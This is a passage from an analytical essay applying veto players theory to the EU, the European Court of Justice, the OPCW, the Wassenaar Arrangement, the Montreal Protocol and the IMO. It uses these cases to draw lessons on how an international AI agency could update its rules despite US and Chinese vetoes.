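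Tsebelis, Jensen and colleagues (2001) examined this dispute in *Legislative Procedures in the European Union*, using the legislative history of some 5,000 parliamentary amendments under the two procedures. Such data allow a direct comparison of acceptance rates, but the rates are hard to interpret because they depend on what the Parliament asks for. If the Parliament proposes 9 and settles for 6, it has a worse record than if it proposes 5.9 and gets it, even though it ends up with a law it prefers.

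Later versions of codecision moved the power to propose to a conciliation committee, where equal delegations from the Council and the Parliament negotiate a joint text if the two institutions still disagree after their readings. König, Lindberg and colleagues (2007) point out that neither institution can amend this text, which gives the committee agenda-setting power.

*Bicameral politics in the European Union* finds the same kind of power in the Council, contrary to the common view that the two institutions are now equals. The Parliament can adopt its first-reading position by a majority of those voting, but it needs a majority of all its members to change the Council's text at second reading. The Parliament can therefore accept the Council's text more easily than it can change it.

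The Parliament has also gained power by changing the default. *Constitutional agenda-setting through discretion in rule interpretation* examines why the governments significantly increased its powers in the Treaty of Amsterdam, which took effect in 1999. The Maastricht rules had gaps, and the governments did not know exactly how they would work. The Parliament interpreted them to its own advantage and threatened not to cooperate with governments that rejected its reading. Governments could change the treaty only unanimously, but keeping the old text no longer guaranteed the outcome they had expected. Courts and officials can use unclear rules in a similar way.

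### When adoption needs unanimity

In many international bodies, every government must consent to pass a proposal as well as to amend it. Disagreement among governments then no longer protects the proposer, because any government that dislikes the text can reject it entirely. The proposer can choose only within the winset, and the last column of the table shows how small that can be. With the status quo at 0, the government at 1 accepts only a law below 2. With the status quo at 1 or higher, the proposer can achieve nothing.

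The proposer's power grows when every government finds the status quo very bad. If the status quo were at −5, six points from the government at 1, that government would accept anything below 7. The proposer could then get almost any law it wanted between 1 and 7. A crisis can therefore make whoever drafts the agreement much more influential, even if nobody's formal powers change.

States often leave the drafting to the chair of the talks. In *The Power of the Chair* (2010), Jonas Tallberg argues that they do this because negotiations without a chair tend to stall. Chairs manage the agenda, broker compromises and represent the group to outsiders. They also control the procedure and learn the parties' positions in confidence, and can use both to steer talks towards the agreement they prefer. Tallberg finds evidence of this in the EU, world trade talks and UN environmental conferences.

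Confidential information can matter even when the winset is large. States A and B from the earlier example, with ideal points at 3 and 6, would both accept any rule between 1 and 5. Suppose A publicly insists on 3 or less and B on 4 or more, each hoping the other will give way. If both privately tell the chair what they would really accept, the chair can propose 4 and both will sign. But a chair who favors strict rules could propose 4.9 instead, and A could not easily tell whether B would have accepted less.

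The EU's negotiations over its voting rule show what a drafter can achieve against vetoes. Italy was chairing the talks in 2003 when Spain and Poland blocked the text of Giscard d'Estaing's convention. Tsebelis cites press reports that Italy could offer to delay the new rule from 2009 to 2014 or to raise the required share of the population from 60 percent. Spanish delegates had suggested 66 percent, while Germany and France would go no higher than 62.

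The governments settled on 65 percent, but they kept the convention's main idea of abandoning the weighted votes that had favored Spain and Poland. The convention shaped what the governments argued about by writing the draft, and the governments used their vetoes to limit how far the new rule moved from the old one. They might have reached a similar compromise without a convention, but they had failed to do so at Nice.

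### The Dunkel Draft

The best-known chair's text in trade negotiations is the draft that helped conclude the Uruguay Round. Arthur Dunkel, who headed the GATT secretariat and chaired the round's main negotiating committee, presented it in December 1991. Negotiators had already agreed on much of it. Dunkel and the chairs of the negotiating groups wrote their own compromises on the rest, and he offered the whole draft as one package.

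Dunkel could not impose the text, and every member still had to accept the result. But a government that wanted to change one part now had to persuade the others to reopen a package in which concessions on one subject depended on concessions on another. This gave the draft some of the protection that a parliamentary amendment had under the cooperation procedure. A government could also accept a compromise from Dunkel that it could not have proposed itself without appearing weak.

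The protection did not hold against the largest members. The European Community, as the EU's trade arm was then known, rejected the farm section of Dunkel's draft. In November 1992 it agreed with the United States to cut the volume of subsidized exports by 21 percent instead of Dunkel's 24, and to exempt some payments to farmers from the limits on subsidies. Most of the rest passed into the final agreement, partly because of Dunkel's choice of text and partly because the Americans and Europeans threatened to leave the old GATT.

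Pascal Lamy, the WTO's director-general, tried a similar approach in the failed Doha talks of July 2008. Most of the seven main participants were willing to work with his compromise, but India objected. Lamy had much the same office and information as Dunkel, but he had no such threat to back his text.

These cases suggest how an AI agency could revise technical rules faster while keeping the vetoes of the United States and China. Its charter could let a technical body propose revisions, as some draft AI agreements do. It could require unanimity to change a proposal but only a qualified majority that includes both states to adopt it. No other member could then block a revision alone. Either great power could still reject a revision but could not rewrite it alone.

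This arrangement would not help if the existing rule lay between the two states' ideal points. It could also make joining less attractive. In the two-state example, a technical body that wanted strict rules would propose 4.9, which leaves A almost exactly as well off as it would be with no rule. A would expect the gains from the agency to go to others and might stay out, even with a veto. A's willingness to join would depend partly on who appointed the technical body and whether A could influence its proposals before the vote.

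## The European Court of Justice and the chemical weapons secretariat: what officials gain from deadlock

The European Parliament could use its right to propose only when governments voted on its text, but judges and civil servants can change a policy without a vote because they decide what a rule means in each case. Governments that dislike the answer can pass a clearer rule only if enough of them agree on one. Deadlock therefore gives power to the officials who apply the rules. In an AI agency, those officials might keep the rules current when the United States and China could not agree on a revision, but that prospect might also persuade either state to stay out.

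### How disagreement protects an interpretation

Tsebelis and Garrett (2001), in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union*, model this as a two-step game. A court or an executive body first chooses how to apply an existing law. The governments then accept that choice or replace it with new legislation. Everyone knows what everyone else wants, and the officials prefer to avoid an override. If an override needs unanimity, officials can safely choose any interpretation inside the unanimity core.

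Suppose the same seven governments, with ideal points from 1 to 7, meant an existing law to stand at 4, and the court that interprets it has an ideal point of 8. If an override needs unanimity, the court can read the law as strictly as 7, because the government at 7 will block every correction. If the court read it as 8, every government would want a milder rule, and together they could pass anything between 6 and 8. They might settle just above 6, which is worse for the court than 7.

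The table shows the strictest interpretation that this court can sustain when the governments' positions and the voting rule vary.

| Governments' ideal points | Override needs all seven | Override needs five | Override needs four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 4, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

One government with extreme views lets the court do as it likes under unanimity, but makes no difference when five votes are enough. A split into two equal camps is worse for the governments, because officials then have as much freedom under a qualified majority as under unanimity. An AI agency whose members sided with either the United States or China would resemble this split, even if neither state had a formal veto.

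The example covers only one policy issue. When a law covers several, there may be no safe range under a qualified majority, because for every possible policy there may be a large enough coalition that prefers an alternative. Under unanimity a safe range always exists, so officials can rely on it however many issues a law covers.

Officials could use this freedom to correct policy drift. In the earlier example, a rule weakens from 4 to 3, and state A, whose ideal point is 3, blocks any formal correction. But if the agency's staff decide how to count a developer's computation, they can count more of it and restore the rule's effect to 4. B, whose ideal point is 6, will stop A from overruling them. The vetoes alone would let the staff go as far as 6, but A's option to leave limits them to 5. Without an agency the outcome is 1, two points from A's ideal, so A would rather have no agency than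 a rule above 5.

Governments can foresee this and write detailed rules that leave officials little to interpret. Tsebelis expects several veto players to try harder at this than a single one, which can give its officials new instructions. But if they cannot agree on the details, the law stays general and officials have more room to interpret it. Governments could also refuse to pass a law that officials might stretch. Tsebelis and Garrett consider this an extreme strategy, partly because a law on the subject often exists already and partly because laws outlast the officials who first apply them. The first reason does not apply to an AI agency, because its founders have no existing law and a state that distrusts the future staff can decline to sign.

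### The European Court as the voting rules changed

The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interprets both the treaties and the ordinary laws that the EU makes under them. Tsebelis and Garrett use their model to explain why its influence rose and fell. Until 1987, they argue, the Luxembourg Compromise kept the Council close to unanimity and produced few laws, so the Court did the most to advance European integration by interpreting the treaties. The Commission was equally protected from being overruled when it applied laws, but it had few to apply. The shift to majority voting then narrowed the Court's freedom to interpret ordinary laws, but not the treaties, which governments can amend only unanimously. The Treaty of Amsterdam made the Parliament an equal partner in legislation and so able to block an override, which probably widened the range of rulings safe from override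 again.

Some evidence supports this account. Tsebelis cites work by Jenna Bednar, John Ferejohn and Garrett, who found that the Court became less activist after majority voting arrived. He also cites a study by Nicos Alivizatos that found the most active judges in countries with many veto players. But Golub's finding that governments were outvoting each other well before 1987 weakens the premise that unanimity prevailed until then. The Court had also established its main doctrines by the mid-1960s, including the primacy of EU law over national law, so it may have had less left to do.

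Tsebelis later applied the argument to the Treaty of Nice, predicting that its high voting thresholds would shift power from elected politicians to judges and the Commission. Toshkov found that the EU legislated about as fast under those thresholds as before, which makes a large shift less likely because politicians override judges and the Commission by passing legislation.

Other scholars explain the growth of EU law by demand. They argue that firms trading across borders need common rules and bring disputes to the Court, and that each ruling gives later litigants something to build on. Stone Sweet and Sandholtz, in *A Comment on Tsebelis and Garrett*, object that the 2001 article is much more limited than the "unified model" of EU politics it promises. The two explanations are partly compatible, because the veto player model explains how far a court can go without an override but explains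 little about how many cases people bring.

### Whether the threat of override changes rulings

If the model is right, judges should pay attention to what governments want whenever governments could overrule them. Governments often submit written opinions to the Court in cases to which they are not parties, and these opinions show which side they favor. In *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008) compared these preferences with the Court's decisions, using a new dataset of rulings from 1987 to 1997. They considered both the threat that governments would jointly change the law and the threat that a single government would refuse to comply. They concluded that governments' preferences had a "systematic and substantively important impact" on rulings.

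Stone Sweet and Brunell (2012), in *The European Court of Justice, State Noncompliance, and the Politics of Override*, analyzed the same data and rejected the conclusion. They argued that the threat of an override was not credible, and that noncompliance strengthens the legal system because a government that breaks a rule gives others a reason to go to court. Carrubba and colleagues defended their findings in the same issue of the journal.

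The Council's voting rules support skeptics who doubt that the threat of an override sways the Court. In the EU of fifteen, governments with 26 of the 87 votes could block a new law, so the Council could not override a ruling if governments with that many votes preferred it to any likely replacement. Three or four hostile governments that submitted written opinions held far fewer than the 62 votes needed to pass a law. A statistical link between opinions and rulings could also arise without fear of an override, because the opinions' legal arguments may persuade judges and governments may be more willing to write when they expect to win.

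A good legal argument should persuade the Court equally whether overriding a ruling takes a qualified majority or unanimity, but the threat of an override should matter more when a qualified majority is enough. In 2016, Olof Larsson and Daniel Naurin examined rulings from 1997 to 2008 and found that the Court followed governments' opinions more closely where a qualified majority could have overruled it. This is the best evidence that the threat influences the Court, though governments may write more forceful opinions on subjects where they vote by majority.

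The dispute is partly about what counts as an override. *Political and constitutional overrides* separates two meanings. A political override is any new law or treaty text that materially changes a ruling's effect on policy. A constitutional override contests the Court's mandate and reduces its authority. Skeptics often use the narrower, constitutional meaning and point out that the treaties are hard to amend. But about two thirds of the Court's cases involve no treaty interpretation, so an ordinary law can change their effect.

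The article then examines the rulings most likely to provoke a response, selecting from Larsson and Naurin's data the 27 cases in which governments holding at least 30 percent of Council votes opposed deeper integration and the Court ruled for it anyway. Many of these rulings led to political overrides, but none led to constitutional ones. The sample shows that overrides are possible but not how common they are, because it includes only the cases where they were most likely. It also leaves out cases in which judges expected trouble and ruled more cautiously.

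Governments have changed the treaties in response to the Court's rulings at least three times. After the Court applied equal pay rules to company pensions in the Barber case, a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty limited how far back the ruling reached. Another protocol protected Ireland's constitutional ban on abortion after the Court described abortion as a service under the treaties. The Treaty of Amsterdam allowed affirmative action programs after a ruling against a German one. Each change needed every government's consent, so either no government would defend the Court's position, or those who objected to the ruling offered its defenders something in return. Tsebelis and Garrett take the Barber protocol as evidence that the Court sometimes mispredicts governments' reactions.

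### How the chemical weapons secretariat gained the power to assign blame

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements the treaty that has banned these weapons since 1997. All its members meet in a Conference, which can adopt substantive decisions by two thirds of the votes cast if it fails to reach consensus. An Executive Council of 41 states needs the votes of two thirds of all its members to adopt such decisions. The secretariat, under a director-general, carries out inspections.

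During the Syrian civil war, an OPCW fact-finding mission could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but its mandate did not let it say who. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. Because the joint investigation's mandate had an end date, Russia, Syria's ally, could end the investigation by vetoing its renewal, and did so in the autumn of 2017.

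Western governments then moved the question to a body in which Russia had no veto. At a special session in June 2018, the OPCW's Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The proposal needed 71 of the 106 votes cast.

Deadlock in the Security Council led states to go to the OPCW, where more than two thirds of those voting gave the secretariat this power as a new task. In Tsebelis and Garrett's model, by contrast, officials already have the authority to interpret a rule, and they keep their interpretation because governments cannot agree to replace it. If the OPCW had required unanimity, the secretariat could have tried to assign blame on its own initiative, and Russia would have lacked the votes to stop it. But the secretariat would have had no clear mandate and no assurance of money for the work.

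Russia maintains that the Conference's decision was unlawful because it intrudes on the Security Council's authority. But reversing the decision would also take two thirds of the votes, so a little over one third can preserve the new power. In April 2020 the secretariat's investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. A year later the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15.

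Mandatory sanctions would still have needed approval from the Security Council, where Russia kept its veto. That may help explain why the United States, Russia and China all joined the OPCW even though none of them has a veto there. Each could be outvoted on the facts and still block the most serious penalties. An AI agency could divide its decisions the same way, with majority votes on investigations and vetoes on penalties.

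### Budgets, information and appointments

Governments that cannot overrule officials can still restrain them. Tsebelis and Garrett acknowledge that a government can disobey a ruling, and they cite research by Bernadette Kilroy suggesting that the European Court adjusts its decisions to avoid this. Inspectors depend on governments even more than judges do. Syria refused to cooperate with the OPCW's investigators, who had to work largely from samples, documents and witnesses they could reach without its help. An AI agency would need information about the largest training projects, most of which are in the United States and China, and either government could withhold it without changing any rule.

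Governments can also constrain the secretariat through its budget. In November 2018 the OPCW's members voted 99 to 27, over Russia's opposition, to approve a budget that funded the new investigations. If the budget had required consensus, Russia alone could have denied the secretariat the means to carry out its new mandate. But a majority vote does not force a large contributor to pay, so an agency that gets much of its income from two states remains vulnerable to either one withholding its money.

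Appointments can matter most of all, as the history of the WTO's appeals body shows. Members could reject one of its rulings only by consensus, which in practice would have to include the state that had won, so the judges were almost impossible to overrule. The United States complained for years that they were creating obligations that members had never accepted. Because it could not get their rulings overturned, its one effective remedy was to block new appointments, which also needed consensus, and this disabled the whole body.

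Governments can also remove a sitting official. In 2000, OPCW members reappointed the organization's first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, for a second term. In 2002 the United States, which paid about 22 percent of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and sought his dismissal. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have led to inspections there while Washington was preparing for war.

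A motion against José Bustani, the head of the chemical weapons secretariat, failed in the Executive Council, where abstentions in effect count against a proposal. The United States then turned to the Conference, where abstentions do not count. In April 2002 the Conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so about a third of the organization's members were enough to remove him. The following year the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies, ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not return to the post.

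Tsebelis and Garrett think the prospect of losing reappointment does little to restrain EU judges and commissioners, who serve renewable fixed terms. The judges have some protection that Bustani lacked. They deliberate in secret and issue a single judgment without dissents, so a government cannot see how the judge it nominated voted. A director-general is personally answerable for everything the secretariat does.

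The founders of an AI agency could protect its director by setting a single long term and requiring a large majority of all members for dismissal. They would need to do so before granting any emergency powers, because those powers would give governments more reason to want a director gone. The United States and China would probably want a veto over the appointment in return. If they could not agree on a successor, the agency would have no director unless its charter kept the outgoing one in office until they did.

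## Export controls, ozone and shipping: three ways to update technical rules

Officials can keep a rule up to date only as far as its wording allows, and beyond that governments have to change a number or add an item to a list. An AI agency would have to do this often to correct policy drift. Three existing bodies revise such rules by different procedures. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology, change their lists only by consensus. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, can tighten its limits by a vote that binds all of them. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, counts a government's silence as consent.

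The table shows how long some of their changes took.

| Change | Procedure | Proposed | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar list changes of 2022 | Consensus, then national or EU law | Early 2022 | December 2022 | December 2023 in the EU |
| Earlier end to HCFCs, a group of ozone-depleting gases | Montreal adjustment | March 2007 | September 2007 | May 2008 |
| First limits on HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases | Montreal amendment | 2009 | October 2016 | January 2019 |
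| Limits on ships' air pollution in the North-East Atlantic | Tacit acceptance | By April 2025 | Spring 2026 | September 2027 |
| Carbon price for shipping | Tacit acceptance (planned) | By April 2025 | Not yet | 2029 at the earliest |

### The Wassenaar Arrangement: consensus on a common list

The Wassenaar Arrangement began in 1996 as the successor to a committee through which Western states had restricted sales to communist countries. Its members agree on two common lists of items to control, one of weapons and one of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each government licenses its own exporters under its own law. Any member can propose a change to the lists. Technical experts discuss the proposals during the year, and members decide on them in December. Every member must agree, so all 42, including Russia, are veto players. China, Israel and Belarus have never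 joined, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 greatly increased the distance between the members' preferences. Most members now wanted to keep advanced technology away from Russia, which could veto adding that technology to the common list. *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026), by the law firm Covington, finds that Russia has used the consensus rule to block new controls on emerging technologies. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a Russian veto stopped several additions, but the members of Wassenaar and its sister regimes still made small updates. Russia has no reason to block a clearer definition or the removal of an obsolete item.

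When a Wassenaar proposal fails, each member may still control the item on its own, as the United States and its partners have done. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department imposed controls on quantum computers, equipment for making advanced chips and the technology for a new type of transistor. It waived the new license requirement for exports to countries with equivalent controls, which gave other governments a commercial reason to copy the American list. Several, including Japan and the United Kingdom, had already adopted similar controls. The coalition did not need Russia's consent, but its members had to match each other's definitions without a common text.

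This was harder for the EU, because its dual-use list normally copies what the international regimes agree. Covington explains that EU law gives the Commission only limited power to add controls on its own. A Russian veto in Wassenaar therefore also held up the list that binds exporters in all EU countries. Some member states, including Spain, France and the Netherlands, adopted national controls in the meantime, so exporters in the single market faced different rules.

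On 8 September 2025 the Commission added quantum technology, chipmaking and testing equipment, and advanced computing circuits to the EU's export control list, including items that Russia had blocked. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that the European Parliament had until 8 November to object. The update took effect that month. When one organization's rules depend on another's decisions, a veto in the second can also block updates to the first. If national AI laws simply referred to an agency's current list or limit, a veto in the agency would also stop those laws from being updated, unless they let governments add items of their own.

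American and European officials also discussed removing Russia or continuing without it, an idea that WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) calls "Wassenaar minus one". The arrangement's founding document has no procedure for expelling a member, and under the consensus rule Russia could block a decision to create one. The others could leave and form a new arrangement, as the United States and the EU did when they left the old GATT for the WTO, but they would lose Russia's reports on its own exports. That loss may be small, since the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that Russia has tended to treat the information exchange as a chance to gather intelligence.

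No such split had occurred by 2026. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2025) announced after its December meeting that members had updated their guidelines on companies' internal compliance programs and South Korea would take the chair for 2026. Russia was still a member with a veto, and the most contested items were on national and EU lists.

A dissatisfied great power inside Wassenaar can thus freeze the common list indefinitely, but it can't stop the others from acting together. Its veto gives it more power when coordinating outside Wassenaar is harder. For chipmaking equipment, this is only moderately difficult, because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make nearly all of the most advanced machines and agree on the main aim. Coalitions could also get around a veto on an AI agency's chip controls, but not on a limit on training large models if the United States or China objected, because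 a limit that excluded either country would miss much of the activity it is meant to control.

### The Montreal Protocol: adjustments that bind every party

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to reduce the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The original text would have cut CFC use in rich countries by half. Its drafters expected the science to change, so they included two procedures for revising the treaty.

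An amendment can change any part of the Montreal Protocol, including by adding a new substance, but it binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment can only change the limits or dates for substances the protocol already covers. A party sends its proposal to the secretariat, which circulates it at least six months before the parties meet. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment, if they include a majority of the developing states voting and a majority of the developed states voting. Six months after the official notice goes out, the adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and none can opt out.

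The separate majorities date from 1990. Before that, the two thirds had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favored the largest users. Of the 198 parties, roughly 150 count as developing and 50 as developed. If everyone votes, 67 states can block an adjustment by denying it two thirds. That is fewer than half of the developing states, so their separate majority gives them no additional protection. But the developed states' separate majority allows about 25 of them to block a text that everyone else supports. The EU's 27 members could do so by voting together, though the United States could not do so alone.

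The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus and have never needed a vote. They made adjustments on at least seven occasions between 1990 and 2018. In 1990 they replaced the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. In September 2007 they agreed to phase out HCFCs about ten years earlier than planned. That change took 14 months from proposal to entry into force, as the table shows.

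The voting rule may have helped even though nobody used it. A government that knows it can lose a vote has reason to settle for a concession, much as an agenda setter avoids proposals that a veto holder would reject. But governments' preferences were also moving closer together. Scientists confirmed in the late 1980s that CFCs caused the seasonal ozone hole over Antarctica, and chemical companies developed substitutes that they wanted to sell. This fits Ganghof's point that new beliefs can end a deadlock. Seven unanimous decisions cannot show how much the rule contributed, or whether it would survive a vote that a great power lost.

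The slower amendment procedure gives some idea of what happens without the rule. HFCs, which replaced CFCs in many products, don't harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. They were not on the protocol's list, so only an amendment could control them. Small island states first proposed one in 2009, but for years India, China and several Gulf states would not agree even to open formal negotiations. In 2013 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to work together on HFCs. The parties adopted limits at Kigali in 2016, with later dates for developing countries and the latest for a group that included India and the Gulf states. The amendment came into force almost ten years after the first proposal. HFCs were a harder case in other ways too, since substitutes cost more in hot countries. Still, an agency's fast procedure helps only with matters its founders thought to list.

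### The Multilateral Fund

Binding votes make joining riskier for a state that expects to be in the minority. In 1990 China and India, which had not joined, were the states most worried about this. They used few CFCs per person, but they were about to sell refrigerators to hundreds of millions of households. If they had stayed out, their growing production could have undone the other parties' cuts.

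The parties used three inducements. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply. The protocol banned trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside it. And in 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, such as the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory to another gas. The fund began with 160 million dollars for its first three years, and the parties agreed to raise this to 240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

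An example with invented numbers shows why the money mattered. Suppose conversion costs a developing country 5, the ozone its own cuts protect is worth 1 to its people, and the trade ban costs it 2 if it stays out. Without help, joining leaves it 4 worse off and staying out only 2, so it stays out. If the fund pays the 5, joining leaves it 1 better off. Richer countries gain from paying whenever the country's cuts are worth more than 5 to them. The payment therefore meets the participation constraint without giving the country a veto.

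The fund creates a form of collective veto over money. An executive committee of seven developed and seven developing states decides which projects to finance. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both groups. The parties also refill the fund every three years, most recently with 965 million dollars for 2024 to 2026. Developing countries have therefore been able to ask for money whenever the parties tighten a limit. In 2007 they accepted an earlier end to HCFCs as part of a small package deal that promised stable and sufficient funding.

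A great power that dislikes an adjustment has only a few options. It can withhold its contributions to the fund, leave the protocol with a year's notice and face the trade ban, or ask for an exemption. In 1997 the parties agreed that developed countries would stop most uses of the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005. American farmers objected, and the United States asked to keep using it on some crops. After a special meeting in 2004, the parties granted it an exemption for 2005 of more than a third of its earlier consumption, and smaller ones for later years. This preserved the phase-out date and kept the United States in the protocol, though other governments complained that it had asked for too much.

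Money would probably persuade middle-income states to join an AI agency more easily than it would persuade the United States or China. The ozone fund worked because compliance costs were modest and measurable. The United States and China could not easily say how much money would compensate them for limits on systems they regard as vital to their security. An agency might instead copy the exemption, letting a state that objects to a new limit request a temporary, declining allowance for named projects while the limit takes effect for everyone else.

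### How silence came to count as consent at the IMO

The IMO's early conventions required two thirds of the parties to accept an amendment before it came into force. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, and none came into force. IMO's *Conventions* explains that an amendment usually needed more acceptances than the original treaty had, because many more states had joined by then. Few governments opposed the changes, but most had no reason to put a technical amendment through their legislatures quickly.

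In 1974 governments adopted a new safety convention that included all the stalled amendments and a different amendment procedure, tacit acceptance. MARPOL, the convention against pollution from ships, also uses this procedure. At least two thirds of the parties present and voting must first adopt an amendment. The amendment then counts as accepted after a set period of at least ten months, unless one third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object during that period. It comes into force six months later. IMO says the whole process usually takes 18 to 24 months.

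Annex VI of MARPOL, which contains its rules on air pollution, has 108 parties. Suppose 54 of them want an amendment, 20 oppose it and 34 do not care enough to act. The amendment passes with 54 of 74 votes, or 73 percent. If two thirds of the parties must then explicitly accept it, 72 governments have to act, so it fails unless 18 of the 34 indifferent parties accept it. Under tacit acceptance, 36 objections are needed to stop it, so it succeeds unless 16 of the 34 object. Tsebelis showed that absent members can turn a majority rule into something close to unanimity, and tacit acceptance addresses this by no longer counting absence as opposition.

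The procedure is less equal than it looks because the tonnage condition gives more weight to countries with large ship registries. Shipowners register many vessels in a few countries that charge low fees, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together account for more than two fifths of world tonnage. With one or two other large registries, these three could block an amendment that all the other parties had accepted. The United States has little weight under this condition because very little tonnage is registered under its flag.

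A single state that objects to a MARPOL amendment can still opt out, but this gives it limited protection. Article 16 of the treaty, reproduced in acts.co.za's *Article 16* (1986), lets a party declare that it does not accept an amendment to an annex, or that the amendment needs its express approval first. The treaty then treats it as a non-party for that amendment only. Another article bars parties from treating the ships of non-parties more favorably than their own, so a ship from a state that opted out would still face the rule in a foreign port. Most goods that Americans buy from abroad also arrive on foreign ships, so an opt-out would shield the United States from little of the cost of a rule that most other states applied.

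### The net-zero framework and the vote to adjourn

The IMO's 2023 greenhouse gas strategy aims for net-zero emissions from shipping by about 2050. The net-zero framework, a draft addition to Annex VI, would help carry out the strategy by requiring ships above 5,000 gross tons to use fuel that causes less and less greenhouse gas per unit of energy. Ships that missed the limits would buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund to reward clean ships and help developing countries. In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, well above the two thirds that adoption would need. The United States had left the meeting and did not vote.

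The United States then campaigned against adoption. It had warned of "reciprocal measures" when it left the April meeting, and four American departments repeated the threat in August, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025). Shortly before the October session, it published a list of measures under consideration, including barring ships from American ports, visa restrictions, fees, and sanctions on officials who promoted the plan (Shakil and Baertlein, Reuters, 2025).

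In October, opponents also proposed switching to explicit acceptance. The shipping association BIMCO considers this dispute crucial to what followed (*The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting*, 2025). The draft set fixed dates on the assumption that it would come into force after 16 months. If two thirds of the parties, together holding half of world tonnage, had to accept it first, some of those dates might pass before it became law, if it ever did. Supporters answered that the IMO had amended its technical rules by tacit acceptance for fifty years.

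Article 16 lets the body that adopts an amendment choose to require explicit acceptance, but it does not specify the majority needed for that choice. IMO explains that ordinary committee decisions need only a simple majority. If that rule applied to this choice, a simple majority could have made the amendment depend on explicit acceptance by 72 governments, in effect undoing a vote that needed two thirds. The committee came close to deciding the question but never voted on it.

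Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn instead, according to BIMCO, though The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) credits the IMO's own staff with the suggestion. The committee agreed on 17 October by 57 votes to 49. Press reports put the abstentions at 21, for a total of 127 states. Only the 108 parties to Annex VI could have voted on the framework, so states that could not vote on adoption seem to have taken part in the decision to postpone it. China and India voted for the delay, and Japan and South Korea abstained, after all four had supported the draft in April, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC Meeting Fails to Adopt Net Zero Framework*.

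It is hard to say how much the threats mattered. BIMCO notes that many states had abstained even in April, and some governments had doubts about the cost of new fuels and about using a pollution treaty to raise money. But threats against individual voters are effective even when a government favors the framework, because it suffers the penalty for its vote whatever the result, and its vote rarely changes the result. If the framework is worth 10 to a government and there is a 5 percent chance that its vote decides the matter, voting yes is worth 0.5 to it, so any expected penalty above 0.5 is enough to change its vote. A great power with no veto and one vote among 108 can therefore gather a blocking minority by threatening fairly small penalties. Secret ballots would weaken such threats, though lobbying and public statements would still reveal many positions.

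### The shipping talks in 2026

Supporters spent 2026 looking for a text that two thirds of the parties would accept. In February, researchers at University College London warned that any change that won over some governments would probably lose others, according to MarineLink's *No Obvious Compromise to Net Zero Framework* (2026). In veto players terms, they doubted that the winset under a two-thirds rule contained any policy with real effects. In March, the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework.

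The environment committee met again from 27 April to 1 May. Schandert (2026), in *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*, counted 55 states speaking for the framework and 51 for reopening or weakening it. Supporters made up 52 percent of the states counted, far short of two thirds. The committee kept the draft as the basis for talks but let members propose changes.

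inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026) reports that the committee adopted limits on sulfur, nitrogen oxides and particles from ships in the North-East Atlantic at the same meeting. The October adjournment had delayed these limits because they were in the same set of amendments as the net-zero framework. BIMCO considered them uncontroversial and called them "hostage" amendments. Once the committee separated them from the framework, they passed under the usual procedure, with 16 months between adoption and entry into force. The Doha Round had a similar problem with customs procedures. An AI agency that put routine updates and a disputed rule into one vote would risk delaying the updates.

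The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reports that observers of closed talks in September thought at least two thirds of states supported a central system of prices and rewards. Later events suggest that the observers were too hopeful, or that some supporters would not back the system in a vote. A working group in November ended without a text. When the committee met on 30 November, it gave up the day set aside for adoption. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations had by then argued that Annex VI does not allow mandatory payments at all.

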